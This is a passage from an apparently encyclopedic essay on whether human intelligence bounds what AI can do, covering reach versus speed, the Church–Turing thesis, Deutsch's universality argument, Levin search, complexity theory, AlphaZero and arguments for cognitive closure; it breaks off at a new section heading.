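# Is human intelligence a bound on what AI can do?

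## What does it mean for human intelligence to be a bound?

To ask whether human intelligence is a bound on artificial intelligence (AI) is to ask whether a machine could solve or understand something that people never could, or could only reach the same results sooner. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers disagree about the answer, partly because they mean different things by the question. Their answers affect how capable, and how dangerous, they expect AI to become.

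One argument for a bound starts from the claim that people "can make indefinite progress on a problem given infinite time", which they don't have. Rafael Harth (2025) made this claim in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, in response to an old argument for a sudden jump in AI. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, had placed the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of possible minds. If they are that close, AI should quickly pass both. Harth thought they were far apart, and that AI with a person's general ability was therefore unlikely to arrive within ten years.

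That remark is about timing. Others start from the same thought about people but draw a much stronger conclusion, that AI could outdo us only in speed and memory.

### Four claims

At least four different claims travel under the idea of a human bound:

- The flat denial: AI cannot exceed people at all.
- The speed-and-memory view: AI can exceed people, but only by thinking faster and remembering more.
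- The no-ceiling argument: people have no ceiling, because in time they could solve anything soluble, so there is no higher kind of ability for AI to reach.
- The training ceiling: AI that learns from human work stops near the human level.

Taken literally, the flat denial has been false since chess programs surpassed people in the 1990s. A defender would have to mean something like overall ability. Vallor (2024) comes close to this position in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, but objects mainly to the word "superhuman", which in Vallor's view erases what is most important about being human. Someone can share that objection and still accept that machines beat people at chess. The flat denial also doesn't require a high opinion of people. Someone might accept it because they believe that thought needs a living body, so no machine will ever match us, but reject the no-ceiling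 argument because they believe that some truths will always be beyond us.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, well-known sceptics about runaway AI, describe a future with AI far more advanced than today's in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), and say they are not claiming that progress will stop there. Williams (2026) sympathises with this kind of scepticism in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, and says that its best arguments concern speed and scale. Williams adds that a responsible sceptic does not assume that human abilities rest on some mystery no machine could replicate. Williams wrote this in the week that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859.

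On the speed-and-memory view, a machine mind would be a human mind that runs faster and remembers more. Someone can hold this view without accepting the no-ceiling argument. An engineer, for example, might think that no mind of this general design, human or machine, can answer certain questions, so AI will reach the same ceiling as people.

Harth accepts the premise of the no-ceiling argument, that people can make progress indefinitely, but he rejects the flat claim that AI can't outperform them. In the same post, he guesses that AI able to outperform ten years of a smart person's thinking might be fifteen years away, and he says he is afraid of AI. Whether the premise rules out a higher kind of ability is a separate question, and the physicist David Deutsch has offered the fullest argument on it.

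Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on AI, holds something close to the training ceiling view. Fortune (2026) reported that LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, separately argued at Davos in January 2026 that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. These models are the programs behind chatbots, and they learn mostly from text that people have written. Yet LeCun readily says that machines surpass people. A month earlier, he said "We suck" about human chess on a podcast covered in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He objects to large language models because he thinks the real world is too complicated for a system that learns by chopping it into word-like pieces. That objection would not apply to an AI that learned differently.

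### Reach and rate

Two measures help distinguish these claims. A mind's reach is the set of problems it could solve, however long it takes. Its rate is how much it solves in a given time with given resources.

Suppose a mind works through a list of problems and finishes problem p at time T(p), where T(p) is infinite if it never finishes. Its reach on that list is the set of problems for which T(p) is finite. We can measure its rate by counting the problems it finishes by a fixed deadline t, which are those with T(p) ≤ t.

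Suppose two solvers can each solve every problem on a list of a hundred equally hard ones, so their reach is the same. The fast solver finishes the list in a day, and the slow solver takes a thousand years, or ten years per problem. In a forty-year career, the slow solver would finish four problems, while the fast solver could finish more than fourteen thousand lists of the same length. Equal reach would be of little help to the slow solver if the problems were diseases or moves in a war.

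Reach and rate can rank two minds in opposite orders. Suppose a patchy solver finishes ninety of the problems within an hour but never finishes the other ten. The patchy solver has a smaller reach than the slow solver, but stays ahead in problems solved for nine hundred years.

The no-ceiling argument is about reach. On the most natural version of the speed-and-memory view, any advantage AI has over us will be in speed. People who hold this view often say that AI will be "merely" faster, but "merely" can understate the difference. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, states that the components of digital computers are ten million times faster than neurons. Thinking need not speed up by the same factor, since one thought may take a computer many operations. If it did, the slow solver's thousand years would shrink to 53 minutes.

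LeCun and Hassabis had a public argument in December 2025 that was largely about the distinction between reach and rate, though neither used these words. LeCun had called the idea of general intelligence nonsense, because human intelligence is specialised and only looks general to us. Hassabis replied, in posts that The Decoder quoted, that brains are "extremely general" and that a system of that type can in theory learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun's answer, as Webull reported it, granted that the brain is in theory Turing complete, meaning that it could carry out any computer program with unlimited time and memory, but objected that it is hopelessly inefficient at most of them. These two claims are compatible, because Hassabis's is about reach and LeCun's is about rate. LeCun also said that a brain can represent only a vanishingly small fraction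 of all possible functions. This looks more like a real disagreement about reach, but that depends on whether the brain is allowed to write things down.

### Which people, with what help, for how long?

Whether people could solve a problem depends on what counts as people solving it. Civilisation produced the Boeing 747, which no individual could have designed and built from nothing. A mathematician may die with a proof half finished, and a colleague may complete it. People who argue that human thought has no ceiling usually have a whole civilisation in mind, with its libraries and generations of students, while comparisons with AI often use one person working alone.

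Tools make as much difference. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems against people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out that a test of historical memory becomes a test of searching once the system can search the internet. They want to evaluate AI systems with their built-in tools, and they accept the awkward consequence that a model seems to gain intelligence when engineers build better tools around it, as if a person became smarter by picking up a calculator. To address this, they propose giving the people in the comparison the same tools.

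The bound also depends on whether people must understand a solution or only reach it. A Go player can win with a move copied from a program without knowing why the move is good. A mathematician can accept a theorem because a computer has checked every line of a proof too long to read. If solving is enough, human intelligence reaches much further than if understanding is required, because people have used machines to solve many problems whose solutions no one understands.

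Published definitions of superintelligence differ on which people a system must outperform and what tools those people may use. In an April 2026 policy document quoted in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026), OpenAI defined superintelligence as systems that outperform the smartest people "even when they are assisted by AI". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind paper, require a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so perhaps ten times faster. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because, with unlimited tools, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task, so no system could meet the definition.

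Neither definition gives the people unlimited time, so someone could consistently accept the no-ceiling argument and agree that a particular machine was superintelligent.

### Narrow systems, general ability and superintelligence

A narrow system is an AI that performs well in one domain, such as Go, and cannot act outside it. General ability is competence across most kinds of intellectual task, including unfamiliar ones. Burnell and colleagues divide it into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

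How well a system performs is separate from how wide a range of tasks it can perform. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework puts these two scales on a grid, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. The top row is for systems that outperform every human. Its column for narrow systems lists AlphaZero and Stockfish, which play board games, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its column for general systems is labeled artificial superintelligence and marked "not yet achieved".

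Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI with roughly human-level general ability. The term first appeared in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. It has never had one agreed meaning. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many definitions. One is OpenAI's, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which requires much more than matching humans. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego think current language models already qualify as AGI by reasonable standards, according to Erika Johnson's report for the university. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because today's models already are.

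A superintelligence far exceeds people at almost all intellectual tasks. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Greater speed and greater numbers can have different effects. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example that a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at the same time would find it only a little sooner than one.

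Someone who holds the speed-and-memory view can accept speed superintelligence, and probably collective superintelligence too, since a crowd of human-level minds needs nothing that people lack except numbers and good organisation. The dispute is over quality superintelligence, which the summary describes as the power to do intellectual tasks that people cannot do "in practice". Under that wording, a believer in unlimited human reach might grant that such tasks exist but insist that people could do them given a million years. Bostrom distinguished what a mind can do directly from what it can do by first building something more capable.

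### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero come up often in these arguments. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that AlphaGo first learned the game from databases of games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself instead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which extended this approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), starting in each case from the rules and random play.

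AlphaZero contains a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses both to explore promising continuations and choose a move. AlphaZero trains by playing against itself, constantly making small adjustments to bring the network's estimates closer to the results of the games and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program that was already far stronger than any person. In a hundred-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy could not play shogi.

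In that match, Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero examined 80 thousand. A speed-and-memory theorist has to explain why AlphaZero won despite looking at nearly nine hundred times fewer positions. The obvious reply is that AlphaZero did much more computing on each position, and had acquired its judgement through so much practice that only a very fast machine could fit it into a few hours. This is fair, but it stretches the meaning of "speed" to include good judgement, as long as that judgement came from fast practice.

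In the comments under Harth's post, one reader doubted that a person with a brain and a Go board could beat AlphaZero, even with infinite time. Harth agreed but thought the example was beside the point. He argued that nothing humans did between learning to walk upright and building a spaceship had required that much calculation, and that a smart person with infinite time could in any case program a better Go computer. In this second argument, Harth allowed the person a computer, which the reader had not.

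## What could a person work out with unlimited time and paper?

Harth allowed his imaginary person a computer. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing asked what someone could work out with only a pencil, a supply of paper and a set of rules to follow. The question was practical, because thousands of people in business, government and research then worked as "computers", doing calculations by rote.

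These workers followed what logicians call an effective method. Long division is one example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for such a method. It must consist of a finite number of exact instructions, and it must produce the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error. A person must be able to carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil. It must also require no insight or ingenuity, which rules out an instruction like "think of a clever proof."

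Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols, one at a time, on an endless paper tape. A fixed table determines each action from the current symbol and the machine's internal state. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that such machines can carry out every effective method. The American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim. No one can prove the thesis, because the idea of an effective method is informal, but very different attempts to define it have turned out to cover the same functions. Kurt Gödel had rejected Church's version but accepted Turing's.

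Conversely, a person can follow any Turing machine's table by hand. Turing also showed that a single universal machine can do whatever any other Turing machine does if someone writes the other machine's table on its tape. LeCun granted the brain this universality, in theory, when he called it Turing complete. A person with enough paper can carry out the universal machine's steps, and so can run any program, including any AI that runs on a digital computer.

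People and machines also share some limits. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, and there are vastly more real numbers, so for most real numbers, no program can print the digits. Church and Turing proved that no effective method can tell, for every formula of standard logic, whether it is provable, and this limit would apply to a superintelligence too. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defends a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis, on which no physical system can compute what a Turing machine can't. An intelligent machine could then solve problems in fewer steps, as quantum computers do when factoring large numbers, but could not solve uncomputable ones. If Fox is right, AI's advantage over a person with unlimited time and paper could only be speed, at least on problems that consist of computing something.

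Some people think the human mind can do more than any Turing machine. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that certain systems of rules are consistent, which by Gödel's incompleteness theorem no machine bound by those rules could prove. If so, digital AI could not match the human mind. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2011) is unpersuaded, because mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before and the theorem doesn't apply to a computer that is also allowed to make occasional mistakes.

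### Deutsch's hardware argument

David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, uses universality to argue that people and AGIs have the same range. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he splits the argument into a half about software, which concerns whether people could understand every explanation, and a half about hardware. The hardware half goes roughly like this:

1. The brain is a Turing-complete piece of hardware, so it can run any program.
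2. If a person can't run some program, that is only because it would take too long or need too much memory.
3. So all hardware limits on people are limits of speed or memory.
4. Technology can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that computer, or the technology inside it, to make their own thinking just as fast.

Deutsch knows that the second step is a large concession. He gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, and says that many cases would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. He still thinks it is important to distinguish a shortage of time and memory from a lack of computational ability, because otherwise the idea of a universal computer makes no sense.

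The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that we can't, much as apes can't understand quantum mechanics. Their minds might have special hardware that ours lack. Deutsch replies that such hardware could only be another computer. Suppose some part of the brain gives people the capacity for love or mathematical insight, and someone is born without that part. It affects the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust would do the same job, so the person could have one added.

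I find the first three steps hard to fault, once the brain has enough paper.

The fourth step is weaker. Patel objected that no one can expand a brain's memory and speed easily or without limit. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a summary of a critique from June 2025, adds that a radically augmented person would have a different kind of intelligence, so the reply is no longer about people as they are. Augmenting only part of a mind also limits how much faster it can work. If a tenth of a task still runs at the speed of neurons, the whole task can become at most ten times faster. To keep up with a mind that runs entirely on fast hardware, a person would have to move nearly all of their thinking onto it. That may be possible one day, but until then the unaugmented person is slower, and the argument gives no reason to expect the augmentation to arrive before the AI. It is also unclear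 whether a borrowed machine's ability counts as the person's own.

A version of the argument on the forum LessWrong compares minds with abstract machines. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no tape. A Turing machine is strictly more powerful, because it can solve problems that no finite automaton can solve at any speed. On this view, people are more powerful than chimpanzees in something like that sense, since chimpanzees will never do physics, but nothing could be more powerful than people. A superintelligence would only be more efficient, and might do in a reasonable time what would take human scientists centuries.

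Unlike Deutsch's argument, this version has a time limit. It covers what human civilisation could do within the lifetime of the universe, without first building human-level AI. The time limit makes the claim more interesting, but universality can no longer support it, because a universal computer may take any length of time to finish.

### Unlimited time with limited memory

A system with M bits of memory, no outside input and no randomness has at most 2^M possible states, because each bit is 0 or 1. Within 2^M steps, it must either stop or return to an earlier state. If it returns to one, it repeats the same sequence forever, because each state determines the next. A system with three bits has at most eight states, so it must stop or start repeating within eight steps.

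A brain has far more states than that. Aaronson uses a rough figure of 10^14 synapses. At one bit per synapse, the number of possible states would have about 30 trillion digits, and no real person will live long enough to run out. But the no-ceiling argument relies on infinite time. Someone with a fixed memory who thought forever in a sealed room would, after a finite time, only repeat old thoughts.

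A brain by itself has a fixed number of states, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton, as is any computer with a fixed memory. A Turing machine is more powerful because it has an unlimited tape. For example, a finite automaton can't check whether any run of opening brackets, however long, is followed by the same number of closing ones, because it eventually runs out of states to count with. A person can do it by keeping a tally on paper, as long as the paper lasts. People therefore need paper, or some other external memory, to carry out every computation a Turing machine can. Aaronson asks whether it is fair to allow someone a pencil and paper but not a computer, and leaves the question open.

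Someone who can look out of the window or run an experiment need not get stuck in the loop, because what they observe can change which state they enter next. But if their memory holds only M bits, they can still be in only 2^M states, so to keep learning forever they would have to forget things. Sooner or later, two different histories would leave them in exactly the same state, and they could not tell which one they had lived through.

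Chance can also break a loop. A system that flips coins may reach an answer that it would never reach by following fixed rules, if the answer fits in its memory. But coin flips don't add states, and only an unlimited supply of extra memory, such as paper, removes the limit on how many states the system can have.

The supply of time and paper may well run out. Aaronson cites an estimate from cosmology that no observable process can involve more than about 10^122 bits. When Patel raised the possibility that the matter within our reach is finite, Deutsch replied that theories of cosmology change every decade or so, and that he guesses there is no such limit. If there is one, he said, it comes from the universe and not from our hardware, and we can still choose what to do with the computation we have. This is a fair defence of human brains, because a shortage of matter would also limit AI and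 so wouldn't give machines greater reach than people. But indefinite progress would still depend on whether the universe has such a limit.

### A short program with no ceiling

Even if time and paper are unlimited, the no-ceiling argument has a problem, because a very simple program can then do almost as much as people can according to the argument.

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the mathematics of programs and information, introduces the idea with two algorithms. If you don't know which of them will solve your problem sooner, run both side by side and stop when one succeeds. This takes at most about twice as long as the better one would have taken alone. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin extended the trick to all possible programs. His method works on any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number or a formal proof of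 a theorem. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets it out in a form that an ordinary computer could follow:

1. Start with a budget of t = 2 steps.
2. Take every program of up to log₂ t bits, shortest first, and run each for t × 2^(−l) steps, where l is its length in bits.
3. Check whatever each program produces. If it is a correct solution, stop.
4. Otherwise, double t and go back to the second step.

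Short programs get more time than long ones, and every program eventually gets as much time as it needs. No program's code is the beginning of another's, so the shares 2^(−l) add up to at most 1, and a round with budget t takes at most t steps. If the search succeeds in a round with budget T, it has taken at most 2 + 4 + … + T steps, which is less than 2T.

Suppose the program that solves the problem has length l and needs time t*, including the time to check its answer. It succeeds once its share of the budget, T × 2^(−l), reaches t*. If it uses up its share exactly, T is 2^l × t*, and the whole search takes less than 2^(l+1) × t* steps, which is Chedid's bound. If the program narrowly missed finishing in the previous round, the search can take up to twice as many steps.

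Theorists describe Levin search as optimal because the factor 2^(l+1) depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem. The dependence on length also means that no one can use the search in this form for anything large. Even a 1,000-bit program, about the size of 125 characters of text, has a slowdown of 2^1001, or about 2 × 10^301. If that program would run in one second, Levin search could take 7 × 10^293 years to find it. Faster computers would hardly help. Nordhaus estimates in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that computer performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. Another 76-trillion-fold improvement would still leave a search of about 10^280 years.

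Given infinite time, Levin search, a program of a few lines, would solve every problem with checkable answers that any program can solve. It would also find a proof of every statement provable in a given formal system. If being able to solve anything soluble in infinite time means having no ceiling, then Levin search has no ceiling on these problems. Yet no one would conclude that nothing could surpass it in any way that matters. The infinite-time standard can't distinguish Levin search from Einstein, so it can't show that nothing could surpass Einstein in an important way.

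A defender of the no-ceiling argument can say that people do more than solve problems with checkable answers. Extending Levin search only partly answers this. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an algorithm that searches through proofs for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time. It spends most of its time running the fastest program it has found so far. The slowdown is then only a factor of five, plus a fixed delay that grows exponentially with the length of the proof and is usually enormous. Hutter notes that the algorithm does not help at all with poorly specified problems. Many of the questions people care about are poorly specified, such as what would count as an explanation of consciousness. So people may well have something that Levin search lacks. But if so, it is an ability to pose questions and judge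 explanations, which they don't get from having infinite time.

People also don't start from scratch on every problem. Chedid recalls that Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, proposed in 1985 to store earlier solutions and let new programs call on them by short references. If our 1,000-bit program could be written as ten references of ten bits each, the slowdown would fall from about 10^301 to about 10^30, which is still hopeless for a program that takes a second. Stored knowledge speeds up the search without letting it solve any problem it couldn't eventually solve anyway, yet such knowledge is a large part of what we usually mean by intelligence.

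### When slower means never

Aaronson says that almost all the problems people want to solve turn out to be computable, so the real question for computer scientists is which ones are feasible. Complexity theory studies how the time or memory that a problem needs grows with its size, n. Researchers usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2^n.

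At a billion steps a second, an algorithm that takes n² steps solves a problem of size 100 in a hundred-thousandth of a second, while one that takes 2^n steps needs 40 trillion years. Doubling the computer's speed lets the second algorithm solve a problem of size 101 in the same time. An algorithm that takes n^10000 steps counts as efficient even though it is useless, but such cases rarely come up in practice.

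Aaronson places exponential gaps between two less useful kinds of difference. The gap between n steps and 2n steps depends too much on the details of the machine. The gap between finite and infinite time is too coarse to capture differences we care about, such as that between finding a solution and checking one. In the no-ceiling argument, only the gap between finite and infinite counts.

In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel considered the task of finding out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can do this by trying every string of symbols. When n is 1,000, that means roughly 2^1000 strings, and Aaronson remarks that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the computer finished. Gödel pointed out that a machine that needed only about n or n² steps could replace the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions,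 apart from choosing the axioms. With unlimited time, the slow search could answer all the same questions. The general form of Gödel's question is now the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts think not, but no one has proved it.

Aaronson imagines a table that lists every possible conversation of up to 10^20 bits, with a sensible reply next to each. A computer that looked up its replies in this table could pass for a person. The table is finite, though too large to fit in the observable universe. Computability alone therefore can't rule out a machine that talks like us, or show that such a machine is any better than a table.

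For some games, the difficulty has been proved unavoidable. Ordinary chess is a single finite problem, so mathematicians study how its difficulty grows by generalising it to n-by-n boards. Without a limit on the length of games, working out who should win from a given position is then as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. The same is true of Go under Japanese rules. A 1965 theorem shows that some of those problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, so these generalised games have none either, and this limit applies to AI as well as to people.

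But running time depends on method as well as clock speed. Aaronson's example is the pigeonhole principle: if you put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes, at least two must share. A person sees this at once. A standard solving program of the kind Aaronson describes, given the problem as a long logical formula, will try one arrangement after another, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. The program may check arrangements millions of times faster than a person and still take longer, because it never finds the reason they all fail.

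Given unlimited time, the person and the solver would both reach the answer, so on the speed-and-memory view they differ only in speed. But the person is faster because of an idea. An AI might have the same kind of advantage over us, and see at once why something is impossible where we could see only an endless list of cases to try.

### Typical cases and good guesses

Some sceptics have used complexity theory to argue that AI can't get far ahead of us. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who suggests that the difficulty of designing a mind may grow much faster than the mind's intelligence. If it grows with the square of intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

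*Complexity no Bar to AI* answers that results of this kind are usually about exact solutions for every case, including the worst. Real problems are often easier. In the worst case, the travelling salesman problem is intractable at any realistic size, but people have found the best route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the best possible. People can also often change the problem, for example by putting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot with poor vision to follow. And complexity theory ignores constant factors, so one solver may be a thousand times faster than another even if the difficulty grows at the same rate for both.

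*10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or of people. Aaronson answers a similar criticism by noting that researchers also study how hard problems are on average, largely because cryptography depends on it. For a few problems, such as the discrete logarithm, a random case is known to be as hard as the hardest. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that some problems with easily checked answers are hard on average, though this too is unproved.

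The reply still works against Naam, but it doesn't support the infinite-time standard, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* also rejects. The paper suggests that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might come to understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist, and most of the understanding would be in the notebooks. If anything, approximation leaves more room for AI to surpass us, because when no one can find the perfect answer, everyone has to rely on good guesses, and some guesses are much better than others.

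### Playing Go by hand

AlphaZero relies on good guesses. Neither it nor anyone else has solved Go on a full-sized board. Arithmetic can partly settle whether a person with only a board and infinite time could beat it.

In Go, a player has about 250 legal moves on an average turn. Suppose a person tries to play perfectly by following every possible continuation and, for simplicity, that every game ends after 150 moves. There are then about 10^360 games to consider. The person wouldn't need paper, because someone who goes through the games in a fixed order has to remember only the current game and the best result so far at each turn, and strong players can remember a whole game. At one game a second, choosing the first move would take about 10^352 years. So in principle, infinite time would be enough for someone who never died or made a mistake. But a person who made one mistake in every trillion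 games would make about 10^348 mistakes.

Unlimited paper allows a much quicker method. Each of the 361 points on the board is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. The person lists them all twice, once for each player's turn, and marks the winner wherever the game is over. They then work backwards, marking a position as won if some move from it leaves the opponent in a lost one. Go's rules against repeating a position would complicate this. Even without those rules, writing down one position a second would take about 10^165 years, which is still shorter than the time needed without paper by a factor of very roughly 10^187. The list would also have about 10^50 times as many entries as the number of bits the cosmological estimate allows.

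The person could instead do what AlphaZero does. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), AlphaZero uses the same network design as AlphaGo Zero and ran 800 simulations per search in training. The smaller version of that network has 39 main layers. Each layer produces 256 numbers for each of the 361 points on a Go board. In every layer but the first, each number is a weighted sum of 2,304 numbers from the layer before. That comes to 213 million multiplications a layer, or about eight billion for the whole network.

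If a person takes ten seconds for each multiplication and its addition, evaluating one position takes 2,600 years without sleep. They could then play the move to which the network gives the highest probability. To search as AlphaZero did in training, they would have to evaluate about 800 positions per move. That takes two million years a move, or about 250 million years for a game in which they make 120 moves. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examines 16,000 positions a second in Go, so it does the same search in a twentieth of a second. In a minute it could examine 960,000 positions, which would take the person 2.5 billion years.

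Two million years is a tiny fraction of the time needed to search the whole game. The network's weights would fit on about 22,000 pages, at a thousand numbers a page. If the work could be divided perfectly, 750 million people calculating day and night could make one move a day without needing to know how to play Go.

The person would still need AlphaZero's weights, which came from its training. Producing their own by the same method, with a million practice games of 200 moves each, would take about 400 trillion years, some 30,000 times the age of the universe.

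## Are there ideas people could never understand?

A group of people who divided AlphaZero's arithmetic among themselves would play excellent Go without any of them needing to know why a move was good. With enough time, perhaps they could work it out. But if there are ideas that people could never understand, more time won't help with those, and an AI with a different kind of mind might grasp them.

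### Universal explainers

The software half of David Deutsch's argument is that no ideas are beyond human understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can create and understand any explanation that any mind could understand.

Deutsch thinks a good explanation is hard to vary. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons and also implies that Australia has winter while Europe has summer, so no one could change the details much without spoiling the explanation. The Greek myth that a goddess's grief brings winter would work just as well with a different goddess or emotion.

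Deutsch rejects the idea that an AI could understand things people can't because people lack something, other than speed or memory, that no machine could supply. He thinks this amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

When Patel asked what could falsify this view, Deutsch said no experiment could, because it is a philosophical theory. He defends it by arguing that every particular claim of a limit is a bad explanation, because anyone could make the same claim about anything. For example, someone might say that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago and will recite a fixed script for the next few minutes. No one could refute this without examining Patel, but no one has a reason to believe it either. Deutsch says the same of the bare claim that simulating a brain is impossible.

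Deutsch accepts limits when there is an argument for them. Mathematicians have proved that some questions are undecidable, meaning that no proof within a given system can settle them. Deutsch told Patel that almost all mathematical propositions are like this, but he doesn't think this stops us from understanding nature. If a law of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists would write the function as f(x) and study its properties. They couldn't work out all its values, so they would make fewer predictions, but they would still understand the law.

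Mathematicians already understand some functions that no program can compute. For example, let S(n) be the largest number of steps taken by any program of n instructions that eventually stops. No program can compute S(n) for every n, but the definition is easy to understand, and mathematicians can prove that S grows faster than any function a program can compute. So Deutsch is probably right that a limit on calculation need not be a limit on understanding. But his claim only covers what can be explained, and some truths may have no explanation.

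The charge of bad explanation is a good reason not to believe in a particular limit without an argument for it, but it doesn't show that there are no limits. It may even lead us to reject a true claim, since a mind that couldn't form some concept might also be unable to say what it was missing. People can sometimes prove a limit from a mind's structure, just as they can prove that a machine with a fixed number of states can't match brackets in runs of arbitrary length. Several philosophers have looked for such an argument about people.

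### The case for closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn defined a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property or theory. The definition doesn't mention time, so closure limits what a mind can grasp however long it has. McGinn adds that rats can be closed to a property that monkeys can grasp, and that the property is no less real for that.

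McGinn's main example of something people could never understand is whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. We know our own consciousness by introspection, but we can't learn about neurons that way. We know the brain through our senses, which show us only objects in space, and nothing we could see there would explain why it feels like something to have a brain. McGinn also doesn't think we could infer the missing property, because the concepts we introduce to explain what we see resemble the things we see. He concludes that the property exists and that we can't form a concept of it.

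McGinn's claim couldn't be made about just anything, because he names one property and says why each way of reaching it fails. His claim about inference is the weakest part. Physicists have formed concepts, such as the quantum state, that are very unlike anything people perceive, and McGinn needs to show that they couldn't do so again.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argues that human biology limits which theories we can find. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), he distinguishes problems, which we can approach with concepts we roughly understand, from mysteries, which remain as obscure as when people first posed them. Chomsky holds that children can learn a language from scattered examples because they are born expecting a language of a certain kind. The same expectations would make a very different kind of language hard or impossible to learn in the ordinary way. He thinks our ability to form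 scientific theories is similar, so whatever makes some theories easy for us to find puts others out of reach. He often compares us with rats, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor used the term "epistemic boundedness" for the condition of being unable to understand some ideas. Any plausible psychology has to give the mind some built-in structure, and Fodor could not see how a mind with such a structure could be capable of every belief. Martin Rees thinks that machines, like the aliens he imagined, might eventually understand parts of reality that our brains can't.

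Chomsky, Fodor and Rees say there is probably something we can't understand, but none of them can say what. That makes them more open than McGinn to Deutsch's charge. But they do have a reason for their view. Every other animal seems to have limits like these, and our brains evolved in the same way.

Deutsch answers that other animals have none of our ability to explain things, rather than a smaller amount of it. Patel describes a cat that learns to open a door by jumping on the handle, without having seen another cat do it. Deutsch thinks the cat runs an inherited program sophisticated enough to cope with new branches and handles, and that another cat with the same program would do the same thing in its place. He adds that a dog caught in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no concept of making things worse briefly to get out.

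If Deutsch is right, the step from apes to people is unlike any step from people to something higher. But Patel suggested that the cat has a bounded kind of creativity, in which case ours might be bounded too. Deutsch didn't offer a test to distinguish bounded creativity from a very good inherited program.

### Imagining and representing

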